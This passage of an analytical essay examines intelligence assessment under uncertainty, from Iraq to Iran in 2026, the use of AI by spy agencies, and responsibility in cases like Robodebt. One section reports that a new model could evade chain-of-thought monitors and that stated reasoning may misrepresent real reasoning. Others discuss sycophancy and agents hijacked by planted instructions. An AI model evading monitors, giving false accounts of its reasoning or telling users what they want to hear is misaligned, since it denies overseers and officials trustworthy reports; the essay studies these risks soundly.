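The scales differ most near the middle. If analysts give something a 40% chance, an American paper should call it "unlikely" and a British one a "realistic possibility". A minister could easily ignore the first and act on the second. The British government says it used academic research to match the phrases to how an average reader understands them. That was sensible, because intelligence analysts communicate better with each other using scales based on how people interpret the words than using scales set by an organisation.

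Both countries also distinguish likelihood from confidence. I can be highly confident that a coin I have tested has a 50% chance of landing heads. I might also say 50% for a coin I have never seen, but with low confidence, since one look at it could change my mind. American analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Under these rules, a fair summary in 2002 might have read: "Iraq probably has some chemical weapons. We have low confidence in this judgement because we infer it mostly from Iraq's past behaviour."

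The scale doesn't solve the problem of layering. If a conclusion depends on two independent judgements that are each "likely" on the American scale, the chance that both are true is between about 30% and 64%, so the conclusion could be "unlikely".

Fixed ranges make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgements turn out right. If an agency calls 200 events "very likely", meaning at least an 80% chance, and only 120 happen, its analysts were right just 60% of the time. A single event can't show this, because unlikely things sometimes happen. ODNI's directive makes accuracy one of its nine standards and has agencies evaluate their papers against those standards, but it doesn't require them to count how often judgements at each confidence level turn out right.

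Analysts may not use the scale much. A former intelligence writer and editor claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the directive's framework. The writer wrongly assumes that the directive requires forecasting human behaviour in steps of five percentage points, and objects that no one can do this. Its middle ranges are 10 to 25 points wide, and analysts can use the words without the numbers. If an experienced editor misunderstood the scale, many of its readers probably do too.

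### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain again made intelligence public, this time to warn of another country's war. In the week before the invasion, Defence Intelligence, the successor to Jones's organisation, tweeted President Putin's invasion plan. It then published regular updates on the war, which used the yardstick's terms and explained them to the public.

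These updates kept the main promise of 2005, because they gave the public an intelligence organisation's own assessments rather than a minister's argument under its name. But they also put the analysts in public view, which Butler had wanted to avoid for the JIC. Some people welcomed the openness, and others dismissed the updates as a government influence operation.

The warning proved right within days, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked, since analysts can be right for poor reasons. Ukraine was also an easier test than Iraq, because everyone would soon see whether Russia had invaded, and the British government had no invasion of its own to justify. A wrong warning would have embarrassed Britain without leading it into a war.

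### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

The American disputes of 2025 and 2026 were a harder test, because on several questions the agencies were more cautious than the president. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reversed his 2003 suspension of the weapons programme. When reporters asked President Trump about her testimony after Israel attacked Iran, he answered, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks" and accused the press of misrepresenting her.

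O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive and stern critic of the administration, calls this a change of course without new intelligence in *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence*. Her two statements are compatible, because a country may be able to build a bomb quickly without having decided to do so. But people who heard only the second would have thought the agencies now agreed with the president.

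In June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. According to AP's *Trump’s Latest Rejection of Intelligence Assessments Reflects a Long Distrust* (2025), an early assessment found that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. Trump rejected it and said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, fairly pointed out that the assessment was preliminary. After it leaked, the White House planned to share less classified information with Congress.

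Trump may have been more accurate than the early assessment, at least about uranium enrichment. Gabbard's written testimony of March 2026 also described Iran's enrichment programme as "obliterated". But Trump made his claim within days of the strikes, when his own analysts were still assessing the damage.

In 2025, Gabbard's office dismissed the acting leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, after they had produced a judgement on Venezuela that contradicted White House claims. The order of events doesn't prove that the judgement caused the dismissals. But other analysts could still conclude that disagreeing with the president puts their jobs at risk, and that belief alone could lead them to politicise their assessments without being told to.

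On 28 February 2026 the United States joined Israel in a war against Iran, which the White House said posed an "imminent nuclear threat". Joe Kent, the administration's top counterterrorism official, resigned on 17 March because he saw no imminent threat. Gabbard testified to the Senate the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *Gabbard Dodges Questions on Whether Iran Was ‘Imminent Threat’* reports that her written statement included the finding that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment programme since the 2025 strikes. She left this out when she spoke. When Senator Mark Warner asked whether she had done so because of the president's claim, she said she had been running out of time.

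As the reforms intended, the agencies had put in writing a conclusion that undercut one of the main reasons for the war. But anyone who only listened to the hearing missed it. Directive 203 governs analytic products but does not cover which parts of them a director reads aloud.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had assessed that there was an imminent nuclear threat. She answered that only the president could determine what was imminent. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering* objects that judging capability, intent and timing is the core of the agencies' work.

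Gabbard was partly right, since a president may decide that a danger two years away is too close to accept. But whether Iran is enriching uranium and how long it would need to build a bomb are questions of fact. By treating those as the president's to decide too, she avoided giving the Senate the agencies' answers. Lord Goldsmith did something similar in 2003, when he left it to Blair to determine whether Iraq was in breach.

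John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, was more forthcoming. Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* reports his testimony that Iran "posed an immediate threat" and that the intelligence did not suggest it had given up its nuclear ambitions. WHEE's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'* also quotes him as saying that the 2025 strikes had left Iran "unwilling and incapable" of enriching uranium to 60%, a level not far below weapons grade. Iran could have kept its nuclear ambitions after losing the ability to pursue them, but the public had to work out how these claims fitted together.

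A joint assessment could have explained this and any disagreement among the agencies. But the CIA stopped co-authoring the National Intelligence Council's assessments in 2025, according to *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report that NDTV published shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the Iran war. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's process, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to historical levels. Japan Today's *Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission* attributes much of the trouble to a dispute over a task force that Gabbard set up.

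If the officials are right, this is a worse position than in 2002 in one respect. The Iraq estimate was a bad paper, but anyone who read it could see the State Department's dissent. The CIA still sends its own analysis to the president, but no other agency adds a dissent to a paper the CIA writes alone. Directive 203 sets rules for how analysts write an assessment but does not require the agencies to produce one together.

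Two former officials and one current official also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. They did not say on which subjects, so it is impossible to check whether this affected the intelligence on Iran.

O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that the failure over Iran was in the president's decisions, not the analysis. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* supports him, reporting from The Wall Street Journal that intelligence and senior officials warned Trump before the attack that war could bring heavy casualties and attacks across the region. By mid-March Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. On this evidence, Trump can't say, as Bush and Blair could, that his analysts misled him about the main danger, though he can cite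 Ratcliffe's view that the threat was immediate.

### Which rules bind leaders

British ministers face a few rules. In 2005 the government promised to keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication. It also circulated a confidential guide to remind readers of the limits of intelligence. Blair promised that in future a small group like the one he had used for Iraq would operate as a formal Cabinet committee.

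Since 2010 ministers have considered such decisions in the National Security Council, a Cabinet committee where the JIC's chairman opens each meeting with an assessment. If ministers summarise the government lawyers' written advice for the Cabinet, the Ministerial Code, which sets the rules of conduct for ministers, requires them to attach the full text. If ministers had followed this rule in March 2003, the Cabinet would have been much more likely to see Goldsmith's doubts.

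The prime minister issues the code and decides what happens to a minister who breaks it, so these rules bind ministers about as firmly as the prime minister wants. By March 2018 the government was calling its procedures "Chilcot compliant". The Tablet's *Did the May administration follow its own prescriptions* points out that readers had to search other documents to find out what the phrase meant.

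The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee wanted a stronger rule, modelled on the one for public money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the department's top official considers improper or wasteful, the official can object in writing. The minister must then give a written direction for the spending to go ahead, and Parliament can see who was responsible. The committee proposed the same procedure for a prime minister who bypasses the proper process for a major decision.

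The government refused, replying that officials are personally responsible for public money, whereas on policy they advise and ministers decide. It said another procedure could create "unnecessary antagonism", and that no one had bypassed the Cabinet or the National Security Council since 2010. The committee said it was disappointed. The distinction between money and policy is real, but it is strange that a wasteful contract leaves a clearer record of who was responsible than a decision to go to war.

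Such a rule might have achieved little in 2003, because the Cabinet Secretary would have had to demand the direction, and Lord Turnbull, who held the post, later defended the way Blair's small group had worked. But a Cabinet Secretary less satisfied with that approach could have used the rule to make Blair put in writing that he was going ahead without proper Cabinet papers.

American leaders have even fewer obligations. Directive 203 assigns duties to analysts, the ombuds, a deputy director and the heads of agencies, but none to the president or his staff. The president can still choose what to declassify. In Homeland Security Newswire's *What They Want to Hear*, a former CIA analyst who worked in Trump's White House complains that the White House released selected raw reports in 2026 to support claims of election interference. She says the agencies' finished analysis did not support those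 claims. Raw reports reach the public without the caveats and alternatives that the directive requires in an assessment.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 does bind presidents, and generally gives them 60 days to obtain Congress's approval for a war or withdraw. According to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026), Trump said on 1 May 2026 that the deadline did not apply to Iran because hostilities had "terminated", though his letter to Congress made clear that the war might be far from over. The law requires Congress's consent but does not require the president to have good evidence for the war. Congress gave Bush that consent for Iraq in October 2002, when most senators had probably not read the whole estimate.

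## How AI analysis resembles and differs from an intelligence assessment

Both governments wrote their post-Iraq rules for human analysts, who now share some of their work with AI systems. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements, edit their papers and compare them with the standards for good analysis. The AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", he said, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with AI helping to draft the key judgements, which busy readers rely on, because whoever drafts them has to decide what the evidence shows and how firmly to say so.

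*ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Leaders can't watch a foreign government's meetings themselves, so they have an intelligence service observe the world and make sense of it for them. If analysts then delegate part of the sense-making to an AI system, the leader receives opaque AI analysis, a judgement whose actual reasoning its user can't inspect or reproduce unaided. The leader is then in a position much like Bush's or Blair's, except that the analysts may not be able to inspect the reasoning either.

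### What the agencies use AI for

Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it, which could still be true if an analyst had chosen the material and corrected the draft. The term "intelligence report" can also refer to raw material, so neither account establishes that AI has written an assessment.

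The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises large amounts of public information and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes his director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was also drafting a policy framework to speed up adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

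The main American rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive the office still listed as current in April 2026. Staff remain responsible for any analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what it produces. Agencies must register and audit their models, and test them for unexpected changes in performance. They can waive the minimum precautions against risk if they report the waiver within three days. A separate standard, described by Federal News Network, requires analysts to cite open-source and commercial information in a uniform way, including information from services that use AI.

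The directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may omit this disclosure to protect operations, sources or security. SIS had a similar, respectable reason for keeping its September 2002 report from Brian Jones's experts, and the secrecy still did harm. But an agency usually has less reason to hide its use of a language model than to hide a human source.

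In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security to study how analysts should explain the uncertainty of AI-derived intelligence to the officials and ministers who act on it. For the resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts and officials and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. They recommended that the head of the analysis profession write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations. The UK Government's public guidance on explaining uncertainty, published eleven months later, does not mention AI, though unpublished guidance may cover it.

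### Whether the stated confidence is reliable

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using a tool that covers the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A reader who disagrees with the rating can ask which of these the analyst misjudged. An AI system's confidence figure, such as "85%", usually comes without such a breakdown. It may be a probability calculated from the model's internal workings, or just text the model generated in the same way as the rest of its answer.

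A minister can misread a correct figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system searches 1,000 satellite photographs for trucks that carry chemical weapons. Twenty of the photographs show such trucks. The system flags 50 photographs, including 18 of those 20. Its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 18/20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 18/50, or 36%. A minister who hears that the system "finds 90% of chemical weapons trucks" will probably think a flagged truck is almost certainly carrying them, although 32 of the 50 flags are wrong.

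Hughes and colleagues want analysts to see figures like these and then simplify them for ministers. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help determine the wording of the final assessment. Ministers need something short, but each simplification removes information. In 2002, the doubts about Iraq tended to disappear as people summarised them for someone more senior. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend that the details be available to any reader who asks for them.

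An AI system's calibration is much easier to measure than an analyst's, because the system can answer hundreds of questions in a day. If an analyst says he is 90% sure on 20 questions and gets 16 right, he may have been unlucky. A perfectly calibrated analyst would do that badly about 13% of the time, assuming the questions are independent. If an AI system says it is 90% sure on 200 questions and gets 160 right, the chance that a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly is less than one in 10,000, so its overseers would know that it was overconfident on questions of that type.

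The result may not apply to other types of question. A system that is well calibrated on elections and exchange rates could still be badly overconfident about a dictator's secret weapons. Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as the data they were given became less like their training data. Intelligence is a particularly difficult case because foreign governments try to make the evidence misleading.

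Testing a current model on the Iraq evidence of 2002 would not settle this either, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of how the search for weapons ended. A fair test requires questions whose answers became known only after the developer collected the training data. Forecasts of public events meet this condition, but questions about hidden weapons often don't, because the answers may stay unknown for years.

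### Whether the explanation gives the real reasons

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it for signs of misconduct. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can tell from the text what the model is doing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

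OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

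This is mildly reassuring for intelligence analysis, because a difficult assessment takes a lot of reasoning. But the tests were about evasion, and a model can give a false account of how it reached a conclusion without anyone telling it to evade a monitor, much as people can make up reasons for choices they made on instinct.

Some experts worry more about the trend than about Astra itself. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped Transformer". An ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes data through a series of layers once for each piece of text it produces. A looped one passes the data through some layers repeatedly, so it can do more of the work before it produces any text. The experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until humans could not read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher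 who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

Human analysts' explanations aren't always accurate either. The Energy Department's written reasons, for example, didn't show why its officials went along with the majority on Iraq's nuclear programme.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. A reader who wants to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion can check the argument, whatever produced it. For example, a reader of the 2002 estimate who knew about the tanker trucks could have seen that they were weak evidence. But a reader who wants to know what would change the answer, or whether the same mistake affects other papers, needs the real reasons for the conclusion.

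An analyst can test this fairly directly with an AI system. If the system's explanation is that the trucks were decisive, the analyst can delete every mention of them from the file and ask again. If the answer stays the same, either the trucks weren't decisive or the remaining evidence was enough without them, and the analyst can find out which by deleting more. No one can test a human analyst this way, because the analyst would still remember the trucks.

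### Whether the answer suits the person asking

A commentary in OODA Loop argues that AI systems need the same continual checking as human intelligence sources. Its writers used to run human agents, and two of them once had sources who seemed never to be wrong. Those sources were articulate, confident and popular with senior analysts, but they filled gaps in their information with inference and had learned what their handlers wanted to hear.

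The comparison is a good one because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This can teach a model to agree with its user, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Hughes and colleagues warn that human feedback can create a loop that reinforces what users already believe, and that an analyst who quickly receives the answer he expected may not look for another.

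An AI system has no career to protect, and it won't know what the vice president said in August unless that is in its training data or the material it receives. In these respects it should be less open to political pressure than the analysts of 2002. But users can reveal the answer they want in how they phrase the question. "What evidence shows that Iraq is making nerve gas?" is likely to get a different answer from "Has Iraq stopped making nerve gas?"

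An agency can measure this effect by giving the system the same file with several wordings of the question. Suppose the system puts the chance that Iraq is making nerve gas at 80% when the question implies that it is, 60% when the question is neutral, and 45% when the question implies that it isn't. The evidence hasn't changed, so the 35-point difference comes from the wording. To run the same test on people, the agency would need several groups of equally expert analysts who hadn't spoken to one another.

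The ease of asking again is also a danger. An official who keeps sending a report back to human analysts has to trouble several people, who may remember it. With an AI system, he can ask ten times in a few minutes. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong in the direction he wants, he has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one such answer. Answers from one model are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would differ. The remedy is to report all ten answers.

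A US Air Force intelligence unit has asked how to verify that a language model meets Directive 203's requirements for objectivity and independence from politics. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as a research question. Rewording a question and comparing the model's answers would be a partial test, but it would miss a bias that appears in every answer.

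Such a bias could come from the supplier. Earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on the use of its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated its products a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, Defense One reports. The company is challenging the designation in court. The dispute showed suppliers that displeasing the government can be expensive, although it did not concern the content of intelligence analysis. A supplier might therefore avoid selling a model whose answers embarrass the president, though this is speculation.

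### Whether agreement between models adds anything

Ellis wants the CIA to buy AI from several suppliers, because the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it. Several models would also improve the analysis if they made different mistakes. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing several models' outputs and having people review them.

The value of consulting several models depends on how independent they are. Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and consults three models that are each right 80% of the time. All three classify the claim as true.

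| How the models make their mistakes | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 98% |
| Independently on half of all questions, always together on the other half | About 86% |
| Always together | 80% |

In the last case, two of the three models add nothing. In the middle case, they add something, but much less than a reader would expect from three expert opinions.

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and an agency will often give them the same file. Their agreement may therefore resemble that of the foreign intelligence services before the war, several of which were repeating the same sources without knowing it. An agency can test for shared errors by giving the models multiple-choice questions with known answers. If each question has three wrong answers and the models choose among them at random when they err, two models that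 are both wrong will pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. If they match much more often than that, they share some of their mistakes. Some of this overlap may arise because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, but an official still has less reason to rely on the models' agreement.

Ellis's AI coworkers are supposed to help draft the key judgements and to compare drafts with the standards. If the same model does both jobs, the CIA will have weakened its checks much as SIS did with its 1994 merger. A checker that shares the drafter's blind spots will pass the drafter's mistakes. The same risk arises when one model's output becomes another's input. This repeats the problem of layering, but much faster, and Hughes and colleagues warn that it can make errors accumulate in unforeseen ways.

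### How much officials trust it

Trust is well placed when it matches how reliable a source is. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from a US national laboratory, calls this "calibrated trust". Officials can trust a source too much or too little.

In the British exercise, Hughes and colleagues gave senior officials a scenario about election security and showed them results from a fictional AI system that sorted data into categories. The officials scrutinised these results much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

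The exercise was small and took place in January 2024, when officials had much less experience of AI. They also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study predicted that officials would ask for less assurance as AI became familiar.

The officials gave AI roughly the scrutiny that Curveball's reports needed. They asked how the source had performed before and what else supported it. This doesn't show that they trusted AI too little. Perhaps they should have been equally suspicious of everything else they read.

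They also knew they were looking at AI results, whereas in practice the AI's contribution will often be part of an analyst's paper. Most of the people the researchers consulted thought that a final assessment usually only needs to state that AI was used, because the analyst would already have allowed for its limitations. This is reasonable if the analyst has done so, but in the Iraq case nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking Curveball.

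Large experiments on persuasion suggest that people may also trust AI too much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

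The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information the AI could produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The experiments tested persuasion in conversation, and an official reading a classified paper may be harder to persuade. A persuaded official is also not necessarily misled, since the information may be correct.

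Still, anyone who receives AI analysis should be concerned that detail is easily mistaken for reliability. One of the CIA's weapons analysts defended Curveball's reports partly because they were so detailed. A long answer also contains more claims than the reader can check. Officials can partly protect themselves by asking the AI for a short answer with a source for each claim and having someone check a few of the sources.

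### Rerunning the Iraq estimate

An agency could have used an AI system before the war to test how much its judgement on germ weapons depended on Curveball, by having it analyse the same file with and without his reports. If removing them had cut the stated probability from 90% to 40%, the agency would have needed to find out who he was.

The agency could also replace Iraq with an imaginary country that had never deceived inspectors, and keep the recent evidence the same. Any fall in the model's probability would indicate how much its judgement relied on Iraq's past. The JIC failed to recognise how much its own work relied on that past. The test would be imperfect, because a model might identify Iraq from the details.

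The agency would need to do these reruns many times for each version and compare the averages, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It would also have to keep the exact model it used, since suppliers regularly replace theirs. ODNI's rules on registering models and tracking their origin should help with this.

Agencies can also keep a much fuller record of work done with AI. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the alternatives he considered and the biases he allowed for, usually don't accompany the finished paper. Analysts working with AI could record each step in a log that others can search and audit. Such a log would have been very useful to the inquiries, which had to reconstruct conversations from conflicting memories. But somebody has to read the log, and the Senate committee's staff needed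 a year to read the Iraq papers. The log would also contain only what the system wrote, which may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

An AI system analyzing Curveball's reports in 2002 would have had the same false evidence as the analysts. Some of the officials Hughes and colleagues interviewed thought AI could help validate a source by pointing out oddities in the source's reporting. It might well have flagged the wall that contradicted Curveball's story, but the analysts had explained the wall away and might have done the same with the AI's warning.

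The comparison with Iraq also makes AI look safer than it is. In 2002, someone generally knew about each weak point, even if that knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it or they ignored it. When an AI system makes a mistake, nobody may know why, including its developer. An inquiry can ask the system for its reasons afterwards, but the reply will be newly generated text, not a memory of what happened.

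### The cost of ignoring better analysis

A fair comparison sets AI analysis against the assessments people actually produce, such as the hurried and overconfident National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, rather than against an ideal one. If an AI system does better than that estimate on average, officials who refuse to use it will make more mistakes.

Hughes and colleagues cite research in many fields since 1954 which found that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions. They also argue that analysts who refuse to use AI may break the British rule that an assessment must draw on all available and relevant information, because people can't read everything that agencies now collect. According to an American study they cite, AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, though checking its work by hand could use up much of that time. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*,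 Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the CIA, warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

Suppose an AI and an analyst answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI gets 80 right and the analyst 70. An official who follows the AI only when it agrees with the analyst, and otherwise follows the analyst, still gets 70 right, so he gains nothing by consulting the better system.

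| Who was right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the analyst | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

If the official always follows the analyst, he gets 70 right, and if he always follows the AI, he gets 80. They disagree on 30 questions, so he must choose the right side in more than 20 of them, or over two-thirds, to get more than 80 using his own judgement. If he tosses a coin each time they disagree, he can expect 75.

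An official may be able to tell when to overrule an AI system that is usually right, especially if he knows something the system wasn't told. The system's average accuracy also matters less when one mistake could start a war and another would only waste a few hours of an inspector's time. But most people are probably too confident in their judgment about when to overrule such a system. To find out whether his own judgment is good enough, an official has to record each time he overrules the AI and who turned out to be right.

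## Who answers for a decision based on AI analysis

An official who overrules an AI system plainly answers for the result. Responsibility is less clear when the official follows the system and it is wrong. The official, the developer, the agency that bought the system and the analyst who passed on its answer may each say they could not have known.

### Whether nobody is responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can make this excuse valid for everyone involved. On his account, we can fairly hold a person responsible only if he had control, meaning he knew the relevant facts and could choose freely. With ordinary machines, someone usually has control. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns keeps changing in use, in ways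 neither its maker nor its user can predict. Matthias concluded that nobody may be responsible for some of what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is close to a minister's position. A program diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. Matthias argues that having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it is not a workable safeguard, because nobody would need the machine if such experts were available.

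The argument is strongest for AI agents that act on their own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may depart from its user's instructions because of an error, or because a third party planted other instructions where the agent will read them. It could then commit a crime that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted.

A minister who orders an air strike on an AI system's advice has not lost control in this way, because she still makes the decision. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues the same about doctors. The designer is responsible for how the system performs, and the doctor for acting on its output. We would blame a doctor who never asked about allergies, but if a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have anticipated, we neither blame the doctor nor conclude that there is a gap in our idea of responsibility.

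A system's error rate matters a great deal for a minister, though Matthias thought such statistics were no help because knowing that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that the next one will. If she knows that a system is wrong about one time in seven and starts a war on its analysis alone, she has chosen to take that risk. She answers for this choice even though she couldn't have predicted the particular mistake. If nobody knows how often the system is wrong, she has even less excuse for relying on it alone.

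There may still be no one to blame for the mistake itself, if the developer tested the system competently and the agency used it for its intended purpose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in public accountability. A minister who did nothing wrong still owes Parliament an explanation. Philosophers have not agreed on how to close the gap in culpability, according to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), but a government can decide who has to explain what without waiting for them to agree.

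### The person nearest the machine

Some writers worry more that blame will fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, however little control the operator had. In her comparison, the operator protects the system's reputation by taking the blame, as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling.

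Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but designers had left out the gauge, managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and regulators had neglected the maintenance of valves.

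A minister has a weak claim to this kind of sympathy, because she can demand to know how a system performed in tests, or refuse to use it. The analyst whose name is on a paper that an AI system largely wrote is much more likely to be blamed for errors he had little control over, especially if his managers gave him only an hour to check the paper.

So it makes sense to share responsibility among everyone who built, approved and used a system, provided that each person answers for something definite. Otherwise the problem of many hands returns, and responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) puts it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when everyone has perfect information, a group can ensure that at least one member is individually responsible for any outcome only through an "elected dictatorship",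 in which the group in effect hands the choice to one member. Real governments never have perfect information, and clearer accountability wouldn't justify a dictatorship, but the result does support naming one person for each part of a decision.

### Robodebt

An Australian case involving government ministers tested some of these ideas. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The method took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period.

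Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme.

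Robodebt was much easier to check than an opaque AI system, since a clerk with a calculator could have found the flaw. Ministers could also have had good legal advice. The Department of Social Services asked lawyers about the plan, and they replied in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the Law Society Journal reports. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 without any mention that the law would have to change. By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

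Holmes judged individuals, which Lord Butler had declined to do. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports her findings on ministers. She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed in his ministerial responsibility by not asking "obvious" questions about whether the scheme was legal, and that Michael Keenan had failed to satisfy himself that it was. She criticised Alan Tudge for a "reprehensible" media strategy against the scheme's critics, and Christian Porter and Stuart Robert for misleading statements. But she concluded that Marise Payne, another minister, could not reasonably have known about the legal concerns.

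Holmes was at least as hard on officials. According to InQld (2023), she found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes on the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

In a sealed chapter, she also referred Morrison and five officials to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the commission's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals.

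The commission reported on 11 March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC (2026)). Mark Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because courts cannot use key admissions the two made to the investigation. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

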